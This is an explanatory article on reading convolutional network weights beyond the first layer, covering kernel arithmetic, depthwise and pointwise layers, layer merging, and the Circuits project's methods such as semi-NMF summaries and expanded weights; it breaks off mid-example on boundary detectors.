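# Interpretability of convolutional network weights beyond the first layer

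## What convolutional weights are and why the first layer is easy to read

A convolutional neural network is a computer program for processing images or other data laid out on a grid. What it does depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which start out random. Training adjusts them step by step until the network gives mostly right answers on example images. The network works in layers. The first takes in the pixels, each later layer takes in the output of the one before it, and the last gives an answer, such as the breed of a dog. According to the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), these networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Transformers, a design from language processing, have since replaced them.

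Anyone with a copy of a trained network can print all its weights, and interpretability research tries to work out what they do. This is fairly easy for the first layer, because its weights apply directly to pixels and form recognisable pictures when drawn. Researchers who have looked harder at the deeper "hidden" layers disagree, at least in part, with the usual opinion that there is almost nothing to see there. Their work also bears on whether convolutional weights are easier to understand than those of other kinds of layer, and on whether understanding them has helped anyone build better networks.

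### What a convolutional layer computes

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer takes in a set of channels and outputs another set, often a hundred or more in hidden layers. Each output channel is a grid that maps roughly how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the image. Researchers often call an output channel a neuron.

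A kernel is a small grid of weights, commonly 3×3, that links one input channel to one output channel. To compute one number in the output map, the layer places the kernel over a patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it and adds the products. It then moves the kernel by a step and repeats this with the same weights. For example, a kernel might have −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right. Over a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Over a patch that is dark (0) in its left and middle columns and bright (1) in its right column, the sum is 3. Sliding this kernel over a whole picture gives a map of the places where a dark area meets a brighter one to its right.

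With several input channels there is one kernel for each, and the layer adds their results together. All the kernels that feed one output channel make up a filter, though usage is loose and some papers call a single kernel a filter too. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of an online textbook on deep learning, gives a formula for the whole operation, equivalent to this one:

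$$H_o(i,j) = \sum_{c}\;\sum_{|a|,\,|b|\,\le\,\Delta} X_c(i+a,\,j+b)\; K_{o,c,a,b} \;+\; u_o$$

Here X is the input, H is the output, o and c number the output and input channels, and (i, j) is a position in the map. The offsets a and b each run from −Δ to Δ to cover the kernel, so Δ is 1 for a 3×3 kernel and 2 for a 5×5 kernel. The layer also adds a constant, u, for each output channel. Before the next layer, the network usually applies a non-linear step, the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero.

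The weights form an array K with four dimensions: two for relative position, one for the input channel and one for the output channel. Fixing both channels gives a single kernel, a flat grid that is easy to draw. Fixing only the output channel gives a filter, which in a hidden layer may be a stack of a hundred such grids. K does not depend on the position (i, j), so the layer applies the same weights to every part of the image.

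### Dense, depthwise and pointwise layers

A dense, or fully connected, layer has a separate weight for every pair of one input number and one output number. The textbook chapter derives the convolution from a dense layer with 8 inputs and 8 outputs, which has 64 weights. If shifting the input must shift the output by the same amount, a weight can depend only on the offset between its input and its output, so only 15 different values remain. If each output may also draw only on its own position and the two next to it, 3 values remain, and these form a one-dimensional kernel. A convolutional layer is therefore a dense layer in which most weights are zero and the rest are repeated copies of the kernel's values.

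Designers often replace an ordinary convolution with two that need less computation, a depthwise convolution and a pointwise convolution, applied one after the other. A depthwise convolution applies one kernel to each channel and does not mix channels, so output channel 7 comes from input channel 7 alone. A pointwise convolution uses 1×1 kernels, so it mixes the channels at each position but does not combine neighbouring positions.

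A depthwise layer followed by a pointwise layer is less flexible than an ordinary convolution. If there is no non-linear step between the two layers, the pair is equivalent to an ordinary convolution with weights K<sub>o,c,a,b</sub> = P<sub>o,c</sub> · D<sub>c,a,b</sub>, where D holds the depthwise weights and P the pointwise ones. Every output channel therefore receives a given input channel through the same spatial pattern, only scaled or flipped in sign, whereas an ordinary convolution can have a different pattern for every pair of input and output channels.

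The differences in size are large. For a map of 14×14 positions with 100 channels going in and 100 coming out, leaving aside the added constants, the counts are:

| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | (14 × 14 × 100) × (14 × 14 × 100) | 384,160,000 |
| 3×3 convolution | 3 × 3 × 100 × 100 | 90,000 |
| Depthwise, then pointwise | 3 × 3 × 100 + 100 × 100 | 10,900 |

The dense layer has more than four thousand times as many weights as the convolution. Doubling the map's width and height would multiply the dense layer's count by sixteen and leave the other two counts unchanged. Only 900 of the 10,900 weights in the depthwise and pointwise pair involve spatial arrangement.

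### The first layer as a set of pictures

AlexNet, the network that set off the boom in image recognition in 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer. Each consists of three 11×11 kernels, one each for red, green and blue. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) explains that the three kernels can be displayed as the colour values of an 11×11 picture. The filter's output is a weighted sum of pixel values, so among all image patches of equal overall strength, the one that looks like this picture produces the largest output.

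Such pictures look much the same from network to network. Li and colleagues list "oriented edges, opposing colors" in their lecture. Many of the edges are Gabor filters, which are patches of light and dark stripes at some angle that fade out towards the sides. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call it widely accepted that networks trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in the first layer. Other filters are blobs of one colour, or of one colour against another.

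Similar filters appear in modest networks trained for unusual tasks. Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, trained a network to name the LEGO bricks in a photograph. Its first layer contained thin-line detectors, partly formed edge detectors and many filters of nearly uniform colour in a wide range of hues. The researchers found the colour filters reassuring, since many bricks are easy to tell apart by colour.

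The first layer is easy to read because its input channels have known meanings, whether or not they are colours. In *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Network Protein-Ligand Scoring*, Hochuli, Helbling and colleagues (2018) studied a network that scores how well a candidate drug molecule fits a protein. Its input is a three-dimensional grid with 35 channels, one for each type of atom, and each of its 32 first-layer filters has 35 × 3 × 3 × 3 weights. These filters can't be shown as colour tiles, but the researchers could still tell which atom types each one favoured. Metals and other rare atoms had low average weights throughout, so the researchers suggested merging rare types into one generic channel to make the network faster.

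Large kernels also make the first layer easier to read. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that AlexNet's 11×11 kernels are large enough to show a pattern. Many later networks start with 3×3 kernels, whose nine pixels are too few to show one clearly. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, got round this by measuring the filters as a set. They took the main patterns of variation in small image patches, which in natural images run from coarse to fine, and computed how strongly the set responds to each. For filters w<sub>k</sub> and patterns u<sub>i</sub>, the strength e<sub>i</sub> is given by e<sub>i</sub>² = (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> (w<sub>k</sub> · u<sub>i</sub>)², where K is the number of filters.

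The resulting profile peaked at intermediate fineness in every trained network. The profiles correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 between copies of one network trained from different random starts on three image collections, and at 0.80 to 0.92 between two different designs. Their correlation with the profile before training was close to zero. Even when Chowers and Weiss gave the training images random labels, the profile correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with that of the network trained on the correct labels. They argue that the profile depends on the statistics of image patches, the learning rate and the length of training, and hardly at all on the labels. They derive this for a simplified network without non-linear steps and then check it against real ones. First-layer weights may therefore be easy to read, but they largely reflect the statistics of natural images.

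### Why hidden layers resist the same treatment

Researchers usually consider weights past the first layer hard to interpret. Cian and colleagues printed some second-layer kernels so that readers could see this for themselves, and concluded that deeper kernels yield "almost no interpretable information". Hochuli and colleagues wrote that weights are "only amenable to interpretation in the first convolutional layer". Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues add that pictures of hidden weights may mislead, since non-linear steps come between the layers. Li and colleagues say only that deeper layers are "harder to visualize". The reasons for these conclusions are sound, but they apply only to raw kernels viewed on their own. Neither Cian's group nor Hochuli's tried to find out what the hidden channels represent and then use that to interpret the kernels.

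In *Visualizing Weights* (2021), part of the Circuits project begun at OpenAI to trace the workings of image networks neuron by neuron, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues compare weights to the machine code of a compiled program, which is complete but unlabeled. They name three barriers to interpreting them.

**Weights lack context.** The −1, 0, 1 kernel described earlier detects an edge if its input channel is brightness. If its input is channel 212 of some hidden layer, we can tell only that the output rises when channel 212 is more active on the right than on the left. We don't yet know what channel 212 or the output channel represents.

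**Meaningful interactions may be indirect.** Neurons can affect each other across several layers, and even the weights for a single step may be split across more than one array. InceptionV1, the image classifier on which the Circuits project did most of its work, has "bottlenecks", pointwise convolutions that reduce many channels to a few so that the larger convolution after them needs less computation. Working out how a neuron depends on the wide layer before the bottleneck requires multiplying two sets of weights and deciding how to handle the ReLU between them.

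Hidden layers have very many weights. A first layer with 100 output channels has 300 kernels, while a hidden layer with 100 input and 100 output channels has 10,000. Voss and colleagues mostly studied the largest weights, and they say they do not know how much the many small ones matter.

Their main answer to the lack of context is feature visualization, which produces a picture for a neuron instead of a picture of its weights. The network's weights stay fixed while an optimisation procedure gradually alters an input image to make the chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. The resulting image serves as a rough label for the channel, so researchers can read the kernel as a connection between two labelled channels. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues object that these images can themselves be hard to interpret, and that the method therefore moves the problem from the weights to the features.

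A worse difficulty is that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They observe that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the connection between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

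They attribute such neurons to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. In their example, a car detector in one layer of InceptionV1 passes its signal to a number of neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has at most n directions at exact right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. The network can tell the two signals apart as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

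Researchers disagree about how often a single neuron or filter can be understood on its own. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026), a physics paper, states in its introduction to these networks that typically no single neuron or filter matches one human concept. Olah and colleagues, who have spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, believe that the typical neuron is understandable or, if it isn't, that some combination of neurons is.

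Superposition can also make the largest weights misleading, though the evidence comes from a language model and may not carry over to images. In Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, researchers computed the direct connections between the parts of a one-layer network. Of the direct connections from the word fragment "IN" to possible next fragments, the largest favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Someone reading the weights by size would have started with this connection, which was a by-product of packing many features into too little space and only made the predictions worse.

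### Three senses of "interpretable"

People who disagree about whether hidden weights are interpretable often mean different things by the word, and three meanings need keeping apart.

In the weakest sense, a kernel is interpretable if it shows a recognisable spatial pattern, such as a stripe, a spot or a curve. First-layer filters are interpretable in this sense at a glance. A kernel in a hidden layer can be too, even if no one knows what it is for.

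In a stronger sense, a connection is interpretable when its role in a computation is known. For instance, a certain weight might make a wheel detector respond more when an earlier circle detector responds at the same spot. A kernel can also have a clear role without showing a pattern. A pointwise kernel is a single number, yet its role may be obvious to someone who knows what both channels represent. Olah and colleagues call a set of features and the weights that connect them a circuit, and most claims about roles are claims about circuits. A weight's role in one circuit need not be all that it does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) starts from this problem and studies language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. The zero weights are trivially interpretable because they contribute nothing, and the researchers test the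 remaining weights one at a time.

The most demanding sense requires the account to predict what happens when someone changes the weights. Olah and colleagues apply this standard to circuits and expect anyone who understands one to be able to predict the effect of editing it. A plausible explanation of what the weights do can fail this test.

Deeper networks can recognise objects without the neat edge detectors of a trained first layer. Chowers and Weiss trained networks whose first layer stayed frozen at its random starting values, and on a standard set of small photographs the deeper ones did almost exactly as well as with a trained first layer. The later layers had adjusted to the random filters. What a first-layer filter looks like therefore doesn't show how much the network depends on it. Editing a finished network is a different test, because the later layers get no chance to adjust.

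## The structural argument that convolutional weights should be easier to read than dense ones

There is reason to expect hidden convolutional weights to be readable even where dense weights are not, because a convolutional layer is equivalent to a dense layer with many zeros and repeated values. This leaves fewer distinct weights to read, and their spatial arrangement can be drawn. The argument does not help with reading how the layer combines channels.

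### Locality, sharing and two axes that can be drawn

Locality cuts the number of weights, but the saving is large only when both kinds of layer work on the same large map. The dense layers near the end of a network work on lists of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and they have fewer weights than a convolution between the same number of channels. A dense layer from 100 numbers to 100 has 10,000 weights, while a 3×3 convolution from 100 channels to 100 has 90,000.

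Weight sharing matters more, because each weight applies across the whole image. If a kernel connects a curve detector to a circle detector, it does so at every position. A dense layer that detected the same circle at all 196 positions of a 14×14 map would need 196 separate sets of weights, and nothing in its structure would make those sets match. A convolution's connections are less uniform near the image's border, where part of the kernel lies over padding.

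The remaining advantage is that two of the four axes of the weight array are spatial. A kernel's rows and columns correspond to positions in the layer's input, so a drawing of the kernel shows something about the network. In *Interfaces and Modules*, a paper on how to feed the weights of one network into another, Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) explain that reordering the nine elements of a kernel produces a different convolution, while reordering a hidden layer's channels, along with all the weights attached to them, leaves the network's function unchanged.

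A dense layer's weights can also be drawn as pictures if its inputs come directly from an image or a feature map. Each output then has one picture of weights per input channel. The next dense layer takes in an unordered list of neurons, so any picture of its weights depends on the arbitrary order in which the neurons are listed.

### The channels form an ordinary dense matrix

In *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance*, Weiler describes a kernel array as a matrix of output channels by input channels at each spatial offset. A 3×3 convolution with 100 channels in and 100 out is therefore nine dense 100×100 matrices, or equivalently one dense 100×100 matrix in which each entry is a 3×3 picture. Each picture can be drawn, but the 10,000 pictures are arranged as arbitrarily as the weights in any dense layer. A hundred channels can be ordered in about 10<sup>158</sup> ways, all of which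 give the same network.

A pointwise convolution has only one spatial offset, so it is a dense layer applied separately at each position with the same weights. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, call it a kind of fully connected layer rather than a traditional convolution. Weight sharing still helps a little, because each channel produces a map over the image, and someone trying to label the channel can look at where it responds.

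In many modern networks, most of the weights are pointwise. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022 that competes with transformers, builds its blocks from one 7×7 depthwise layer and two pointwise layers. The depthwise layer does all the spatial filtering in a block (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025, *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*). In the last stage of the small version, which has 768 channels, that layer has 49 × 768 = 37,632 weights, while each pointwise layer has at least 768 × 768 = 589,824. Less than 4% of the block's weights are therefore spatial, and the share falls as networks get wider.

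Even in ordinary convolutions, much of the content seems to lie in the channel matrix. *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (Haase and Amthor, 2020) examined the filters of three trained image classifiers (VGG-19, Inception v2 and ResNet-50), splitting each filter into its separate kernels, one per input channel. On average, a single spatial pattern, scaled differently for each kernel, explained about 50% of the variation among a filter's kernels. For kernels of pure noise, the figure would be closer to 11–20%. Many filters are therefore roughly one spatial pattern and a long list of positive and negative factors. The pattern is easy to view as an image, but the list of factors is a row of a dense matrix.

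### A pointwise layer recombines the kernels before it

Suppose a spatial convolution takes in channels X<sub>c</sub> and puts out channels Z<sub>j</sub>, and a pointwise convolution with weights P<sub>o,j</sub> follows directly, with no non-linear step between them. Leaving out the added constants and writing ∗ for sliding a kernel over a map, the two layers compute

$$Z_j = \sum_c K_{j,c} * X_c, \qquad Y_o = \sum_j P_{o,j}\, Z_j .$$

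Convolution is linear. Scaling a kernel scales its output, and adding two kernels of the same size adds their outputs. The pointwise weights can therefore move inside the convolution:

$$Y_o = \sum_c \Big( \sum_j P_{o,j}\, K_{j,c} \Big) * X_c = \sum_c M_{o,c} * X_c .$$

The two layers equal a single convolution whose kernels M<sub>o,c</sub> are weighted sums of the original ones. Gavrikov and Keuper prove this as a lemma, which explains why they could train accurate networks with spatial kernels fixed at random values, provided that pointwise layers followed.

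A small example needs one input channel and two kernels, A for brightness increasing to the right and B for brightness increasing downwards:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&-1\\0&0&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Let the pointwise layer have two outputs, the sum of the two channels and their difference. The merged kernels are then

$$A+B=\begin{pmatrix}-2&-1&0\\-1&0&1\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad A-B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\-1&0&1\\-2&-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

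Both are diagonal edge detectors. Take a patch that is dark except for its lower right corner, with rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Kernels A and B each give 2, so the outputs are 4 and 0. Applying A+B and A−B directly to the same patch also gives 4 and 0.

A second network could have the kernels A+B and A−B in its spatial layer and a pointwise layer that passes both channels on unchanged. It would give the same outputs as the first network for every image. Someone reading the first network's spatial kernels would describe vertical and horizontal edge detectors, while someone reading the second's would describe diagonal ones. Both descriptions of the weights would be accurate, but the difference between them doesn't affect what the network does.

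*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged. For two consecutive linear layers, multiplying the first by any invertible matrix G and the second by G's inverse has no effect on the result. With 100 channels between the layers, G has 10,000 free entries. A suitable G could make 100 tidy kernels look like noise without changing any output. The merged kernels M stay the same, so they are the ones to read.

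Engineers use the lemma to make networks faster. *RepSR* (2022), a design for sharpening low-resolution images, trains with a 3×3 layer followed by a pointwise one, then merges them by matrix multiplication. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2021) do the same in *Diverse Branch Block* for a pointwise layer followed by a larger convolution. They warn that if the second layer pads its input with zeros, the merged version differs slightly at the edges of the image, because merging effectively replaces those zeros with the first layer's added constant.

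Equivalent forms of a layer can have different weights after training. Gavrikov and Keuper replaced each spatial layer in a 20-layer network with a spatial layer 128 times as wide, followed by a pointwise layer that brought the width back down. The wide version could represent only the functions that the original could. When they trained all its weights, it reached 59.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, against 60.8% for the original. In a similar comparison on ten categories, its merged kernels were less varied. So the look of a trained kernel depends partly on which equivalent form the designer chose. Training may also regularly produce tidy weights out of all the equivalent pairs, and only measurements on trained networks can show whether it does.

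### What non-linear steps, normalization and depthwise layers change

A ReLU between the two layers removes most of this freedom. For example, on a patch that is dark except for its lower left corner, with rows (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), kernel A gives −2 and kernel B gives 2. Without a ReLU, their sum is 0, the same as the output of the merged kernel A+B. With the ReLU, the −2 becomes 0 and the sum is 2, while the second network, with a ReLU in the same place, still gives 0. The two networks now compute different functions, so it matters whether a channel holds a vertical edge or a diagonal one.

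With a ReLU, a network still computes the same function if you reorder its channels, or if you multiply a filter's weights and bias by 10 and divide the weights applied to its output by 10. A weight may therefore look large only because the channel it is applied to has small values, which can mislead anyone who reads the largest weights first. Kozyra and Bronstein note that GELU, the smoothed relative of ReLU used in ConvNeXt, rules out such rescaling. Lindeberg and colleagues disregard the scale of depthwise kernels and treat the shape as the essential part, because later weights can compensate for the scale.

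Mathematicians have asked whether the weights can vary in any other way without changing the network's function. For dense networks that use tanh as their non-linear step, Zhao and colleagues report proofs that, under certain conditions, the function determines the weights up to reordering and changes of sign. In ReLU networks, a neuron whose input is always negative contributes nothing, so its weights can vary with no effect, and there are subtler cases. In one experiment in the survey, such hidden freedom was less common in wider networks and more common in deeper ones. But weights can still be unreadable even when the function determines them.

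Normalization layers rescale the values passing through a network to keep training stable, and two common kinds affect the lemma differently. Batch normalization subtracts a channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation σ, then applies a learned scale γ and shift. During training, the mean and σ come from the current batch of images, which makes the step non-linear. In the finished network they are constants, so the step folds into the preceding convolution, whose kernels are multiplied by γ/σ, as Ding and colleagues show. The lemma then holds again, but the raw kernels have the wrong scale until that factor is applied. The non-linearity during training still affects what the network learns. Ding and colleagues raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by up to 1.9% by training with several parallel branches and merging them afterwards, but the gain was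 marginal without normalization in each branch.

Layer normalization, which ConvNeXt places between its depthwise and pointwise layers, computes the mean and spread across all channels at one position of one image. These values change with every input, so the normalization can't be folded into fixed weights, and a kernel that merges the two layers is only an approximation.

A depthwise layer limits the freedom in another way. Each channel draws on only one input, so A and B cannot be replaced with A+B and A−B. Even with no non-linear step before the pointwise layer, the only way to change a depthwise kernel without changing the function is to multiply it by a number. Its shape is therefore fixed, apart from its size and sign, as long as later layers use its channel.

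That case is common in practice. Chollet (2016) tried a ReLU and a similar function between the two layers in *Xception*, a network built entirely from depthwise and pointwise pairs. The network learned faster and ended up more accurate with neither. He split the layers because an ordinary kernel has to handle spatial patterns and channel combinations at once. For someone reading the weights, the split puts the spatial filters, which can be drawn, in one array and the dense channel weights in another.

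Ordinary convolutions can be split this way too, but they may need several depthwise-and-pointwise pairs. Guo, Li and colleagues (2018) prove in *Network Decoupling* that any k×k convolution is a sum of at most k² such pairs, so up to nine for a 3×3 layer. In VGG16, an older classifier made of plain 3×3 layers, the four largest pairs accounted for over 90% of the sum of squared weights in every layer but one. An input channel in an ordinary layer therefore acts through perhaps four main spatial patterns, compared with one in a depthwise design.

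### Predictions

If this account is right, evidence from trained networks should bear out three predictions.

1. Spatial patterns should be regular. Trained kernels should fall into recognisable shapes far more often than random numbers do, most clearly in depthwise layers, where the shape is definite. Where a linear pointwise layer follows an ordinary convolution, the raw kernels could look messy while the merged ones look orderly. Depthwise kernels that looked like noise after training would count heavily against the structural argument.

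2. Channel mixing should be as hard to read as a dense layer. Given the same number of inputs and outputs, people who try to work out the role of a pointwise weight should do no better than people working on a dense weight, apart from whatever they gain by seeing where in an image each channel responds. Measured comparisons between the two kinds of layer can test this directly.

3. Superposition should hurt both. When a network spreads a feature over several channels with strengths a<sub>j</sub>, the kernel that computes the feature from input channel c, before any non-linear step, is Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub>K<sub>j,c</sub>. This is the lemma's weighted sum again, except that no layer of the network contains the strengths, and the researcher has to find them. The individual kernels may be tidy and still show only fragments of the feature. The damage should be worst in bottleneck layers,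 which *Visualizing Weights* describes as often polysemantic.

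## How researchers read the weights of a hidden layer

A hidden layer can have thousands of kernels, and the channels they connect have no names. *Visualizing Weights* describes a procedure for dealing with both problems, which the Circuits researchers developed while studying InceptionV1. The researcher first chooses one output channel. In a layer with 100 input and 100 output channels, this reduces the kernels to examine from 10,000 to the 100 that feed the chosen channel. The researcher then summarises those kernels in one picture, picks out the largest and labels them.

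### Summarising a filter in three colours

Researchers can summarize all 100 kernels in one small image without knowing what the channels represent. A computer finds three spatial patterns that, mixed in different amounts, approximately reproduce the kernels. These patterns supply the image's red, green and blue values.

The method is a variant of non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a table of numbers by a few additive components. If K<sub>c,a,b</sub> is the weight for input channel c at offset (a, b), the approximation is

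$$K_{c,a,b} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{3} G_{c,k}\, S_{k,a,b}, \qquad G_{c,k} \ge 0 .$$

Each S<sub>k</sub> is a pattern the size of a kernel, and G<sub>c,k</sub> is the amount of pattern k in the kernel of channel c. Ordinary NMF allows no negative numbers, so it can't handle weights, which can be positive or negative. The Circuits researchers use a "one-sided" version. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article from the project, explains that only the channel amounts G must be non-negative, while the patterns S can have either sign.

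Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, had named factorizations with this constraint semi-NMF and presented them as a looser form of clustering. Strict clustering would put each channel in exactly one group and give the whole group one pattern, while semi-NMF lets a channel belong to several groups in different amounts. The constraint can have very little effect on accuracy. On a table of 35 numbers, semi-NMF with two components left an error of 0.27944, against 0.27940 for the best two-component approximation without the constraint.

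To see why the rule helps, suppose a neuron has four input channels and each kernel is a single row of three positions. Two of the channels respond to fine texture and two to smooth areas.

| Input channel | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine texture 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Fine texture 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Smooth area 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Smooth area 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

This neuron responds most when there is fine texture on the left and a smooth area on the right. Because the amounts cannot be negative, reproducing the table takes two patterns. One solution uses the pattern (1, 0, −1) with amounts 2, 1, 0, 0 and the pattern (−1, 0, 1) with amounts 0, 0, 2, 1, which separates the texture channels from the smooth ones. Adding the same number to both of a channel's amounts changes nothing, so the computer may return a less tidy split that fits just as well. If negative amounts were allowed,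 the single pattern (1, 0, −1) with amounts 2, 1, −2, −1 would reproduce the table, and all four channels would be in one group despite their opposite roles.

InceptionV1's mixed3a layer has fifteen neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and a smoother area on the other. The Circuits researchers call them high-low frequency detectors. When they factored the weights of six of these neurons together, the two components matched a group of fine-texture channels and a group of smooth-texture channels, with nearly opposite spatial patterns. When they tested the components on artificial striped images, one responded to fine stripes and the other to coarse ones, and the angle of the stripes mattered little. The researchers warn that the network's design may have made the two components unusually distinct, but they found similar pairs in AlexNet and two newer networks.

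The three-colour picture shows whether a neuron's weights have an orderly layout, so it is a quick check that training has worked. It also makes patterns across a whole layer easy to spot, such as the horizontal stripes known as weight banding. But it does not show what any channel represents, and it leaves out whatever the three components can't reproduce. The colours are arbitrary because the components come out in no fixed order, so Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, used a rule of thumb to keep them consistent from neuron to neuron.

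### Choosing and labelling the connections

To find out what a neuron computes, a researcher ranks its input channels by the size of the weights in each channel's kernel. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, measured size as the square root of the sum of a kernel's squared weights, so the kernel (2, 0, −2) has size 2.83 and the kernel (1, 1, 1) has size 1.73. Their diagrams show only a few connections, but readers can open any neuron's 50 strongest connections to the previous layer to check for cherry-picking.

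Researchers then label each chosen input channel and the output channel with a feature visualization. They compare these images to variable names in a program. An image is easier to remember than "channel 212", but they do not claim that it captures everything the neuron responds to. Later experiments have raised doubts about how reliable these labels are. Using the labels, researchers read a positive weight at the upper left of a kernel to mean that stronger activation of the labelled input channel at the upper left raises the output.

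Researchers can learn more from several labelled kernels side by side than from one. For channel 110 of mixed3a, a high-low frequency detector, six kernels from the previous layer fall into two groups. Some are positive on the left and negative on the right, and the others are the reverse. When two families of related neurons connect, researchers draw a grid of kernels with one family along the rows and the other along the columns, as they did for curve detectors. The order of channels in a layer is arbitrary, but the members of such a family can be sorted by angle, which makes their order in the grid meaningful.

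Sometimes the weights show that a later neuron uses a channel differently than the channel's label suggests. One channel in the layer before mixed3a responds where two textures meet. If a high-low frequency detector used this channel to locate the boundary, the kernel connecting them should have a positive stripe down the middle. The actual kernel resembles those of the fine-texture channels, so the detector seems to use the channel as further evidence of fine texture.

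The last step takes all the input channels at one position of the kernel, instead of all the positions for one channel. The weights at position (a, b) form a list with one number per input channel, and feature visualization can produce an image that maximizes the weighted sum Σ<sub>c</sub> K<sub>c,a,b</sub>X<sub>c</sub>. Repeating this for every position gives a grid of images. For a neuron that detects cars, the grid shows windows above wheels. Each position gets only one image, so the method fails where a position responds to several very different things.

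Polysemantic neurons complicate every step, because a label for a neuron with several meanings is either wrong or too vague to help. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for better units to label in the same five early layers that the Circuits researchers had catalogued. She trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large set. The autoencoders split one neuron that the Circuits researchers could not categorise into features for brightness gradients in various directions, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns.

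Weights can connect such features as well as neurons. If two features are directions n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> in adjacent layers and W is the weight matrix between the layers, Olah and colleagues define the weight between the features as n<sub>1</sub>Wn<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup>. This is the sum of all the neuron-to-neuron weights, each multiplied by how much its two neurons contribute to their features. Gorton, who describes her paper as a very early report based on examples, studied the features but did not read the weights between them.

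### Expanded weights

Many of InceptionV1's larger convolutions come after a bottleneck layer, whose few channels are often polysemantic and hard to label. The Circuits researchers therefore skip the bottleneck and compute kernels that run directly from the wide layer before it. If P holds the pointwise weights and K the kernels after them, the expanded kernel from input channel c to output channel o is

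$$E_{o,c} = \sum_j P_{j,c}\, K_{o,j},$$

where j runs over the bottleneck channels. This is the merging of two layers into one again, with the pointwise layer first this time. In InceptionV1 there is a ReLU between the two layers, and the calculation ignores it.

In a small example, three labelled channels A, B and C feed two bottleneck channels, J1 = A + B and J2 = B − C. An output neuron applies the one-row kernel (1, 0, −1) to J1 and (0, 2, 0) to J2.

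| Input channel | Through J1 | Through J2 | Expanded kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, −1) | – | (1, 0, −1) |
| B | (1, 0, −1) | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 2, −1) |
| C | – | (0, −2, 0) | (0, −2, 0) |

Combining the bottleneck weights with the kernels after them shows that C in the middle position lowers the output, which neither shows separately.

In practice, researchers use software to compute a gradient instead of multiplying the arrays by hand. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an earlier value changes. In the example, raising B by 1 at the middle position raises both J1 and J2 by 1 there. The output changes by 0 through J1 and by 2 through J2, and the total of 2 is the middle weight in B's expanded kernel. Before taking the gradient, the researchers remove each non-linear step or replace it with the closest linear one. The gradient is then the same for every image,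 so one calculation gives the kernel. This method also works in an unfamiliar network, because the researchers don't need to know how the program stores the weights.

Leaving out the ReLU can make an expanded weight wrong. Suppose C is 1 and B is 0 at the middle position. J2 is then −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so C has no effect on the output, although its expanded weight is −2. If B is also 1, C lowers J2 from 1 to 0 and the output by 2. The weight of −2 is therefore right only where B is active enough for C to cancel. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that removing the non-linear steps is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior", but says it gives a reasonable idea of how an earlier neuron would affect a later one if the neurons between them were active.

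Expanded weights can also simplify a connection that runs through ordinary neurons. One neuron in mixed3b, the layer after mixed3a, responds to a colourless centre. Its strongest weights come from several neurons that compare black and white with colour, and their separate kernels are hard to summarise. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows that their combined effect is to lower the response when there is colour in the centre. Weights expanded over several layers often form smooth shapes, which *Visualizing Weights* compares to pictures of electron orbitals. The researchers do not know how to interpret these shapes.

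### How the weights of a boundary detector cancel

The researchers give boundary detectors as an example of where expanded weights fail. Neuron 345 in mixed3b, for example, responds to vertical boundaries between objects. A change between fine and smooth texture across a vertical line, in either direction, is evidence of a boundary, so the neuron has strong positive weights from both kinds of high-low frequency detectors.

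A simplified version has two inputs, the amounts of fine texture to the left (L) and right (R) of the line. The first detector computes ReLU(L − R) and the second computes ReLU(R − L). The boundary neuron adds the two results. The expanded weight for L is the sum of the weights of the paths from L to the boundary neuron, with both ReLUs removed. The path through the first detector has weight +1 and the path through the second has weight −1, so the sum is 0. The expanded weight for R is 0 for the same reason.

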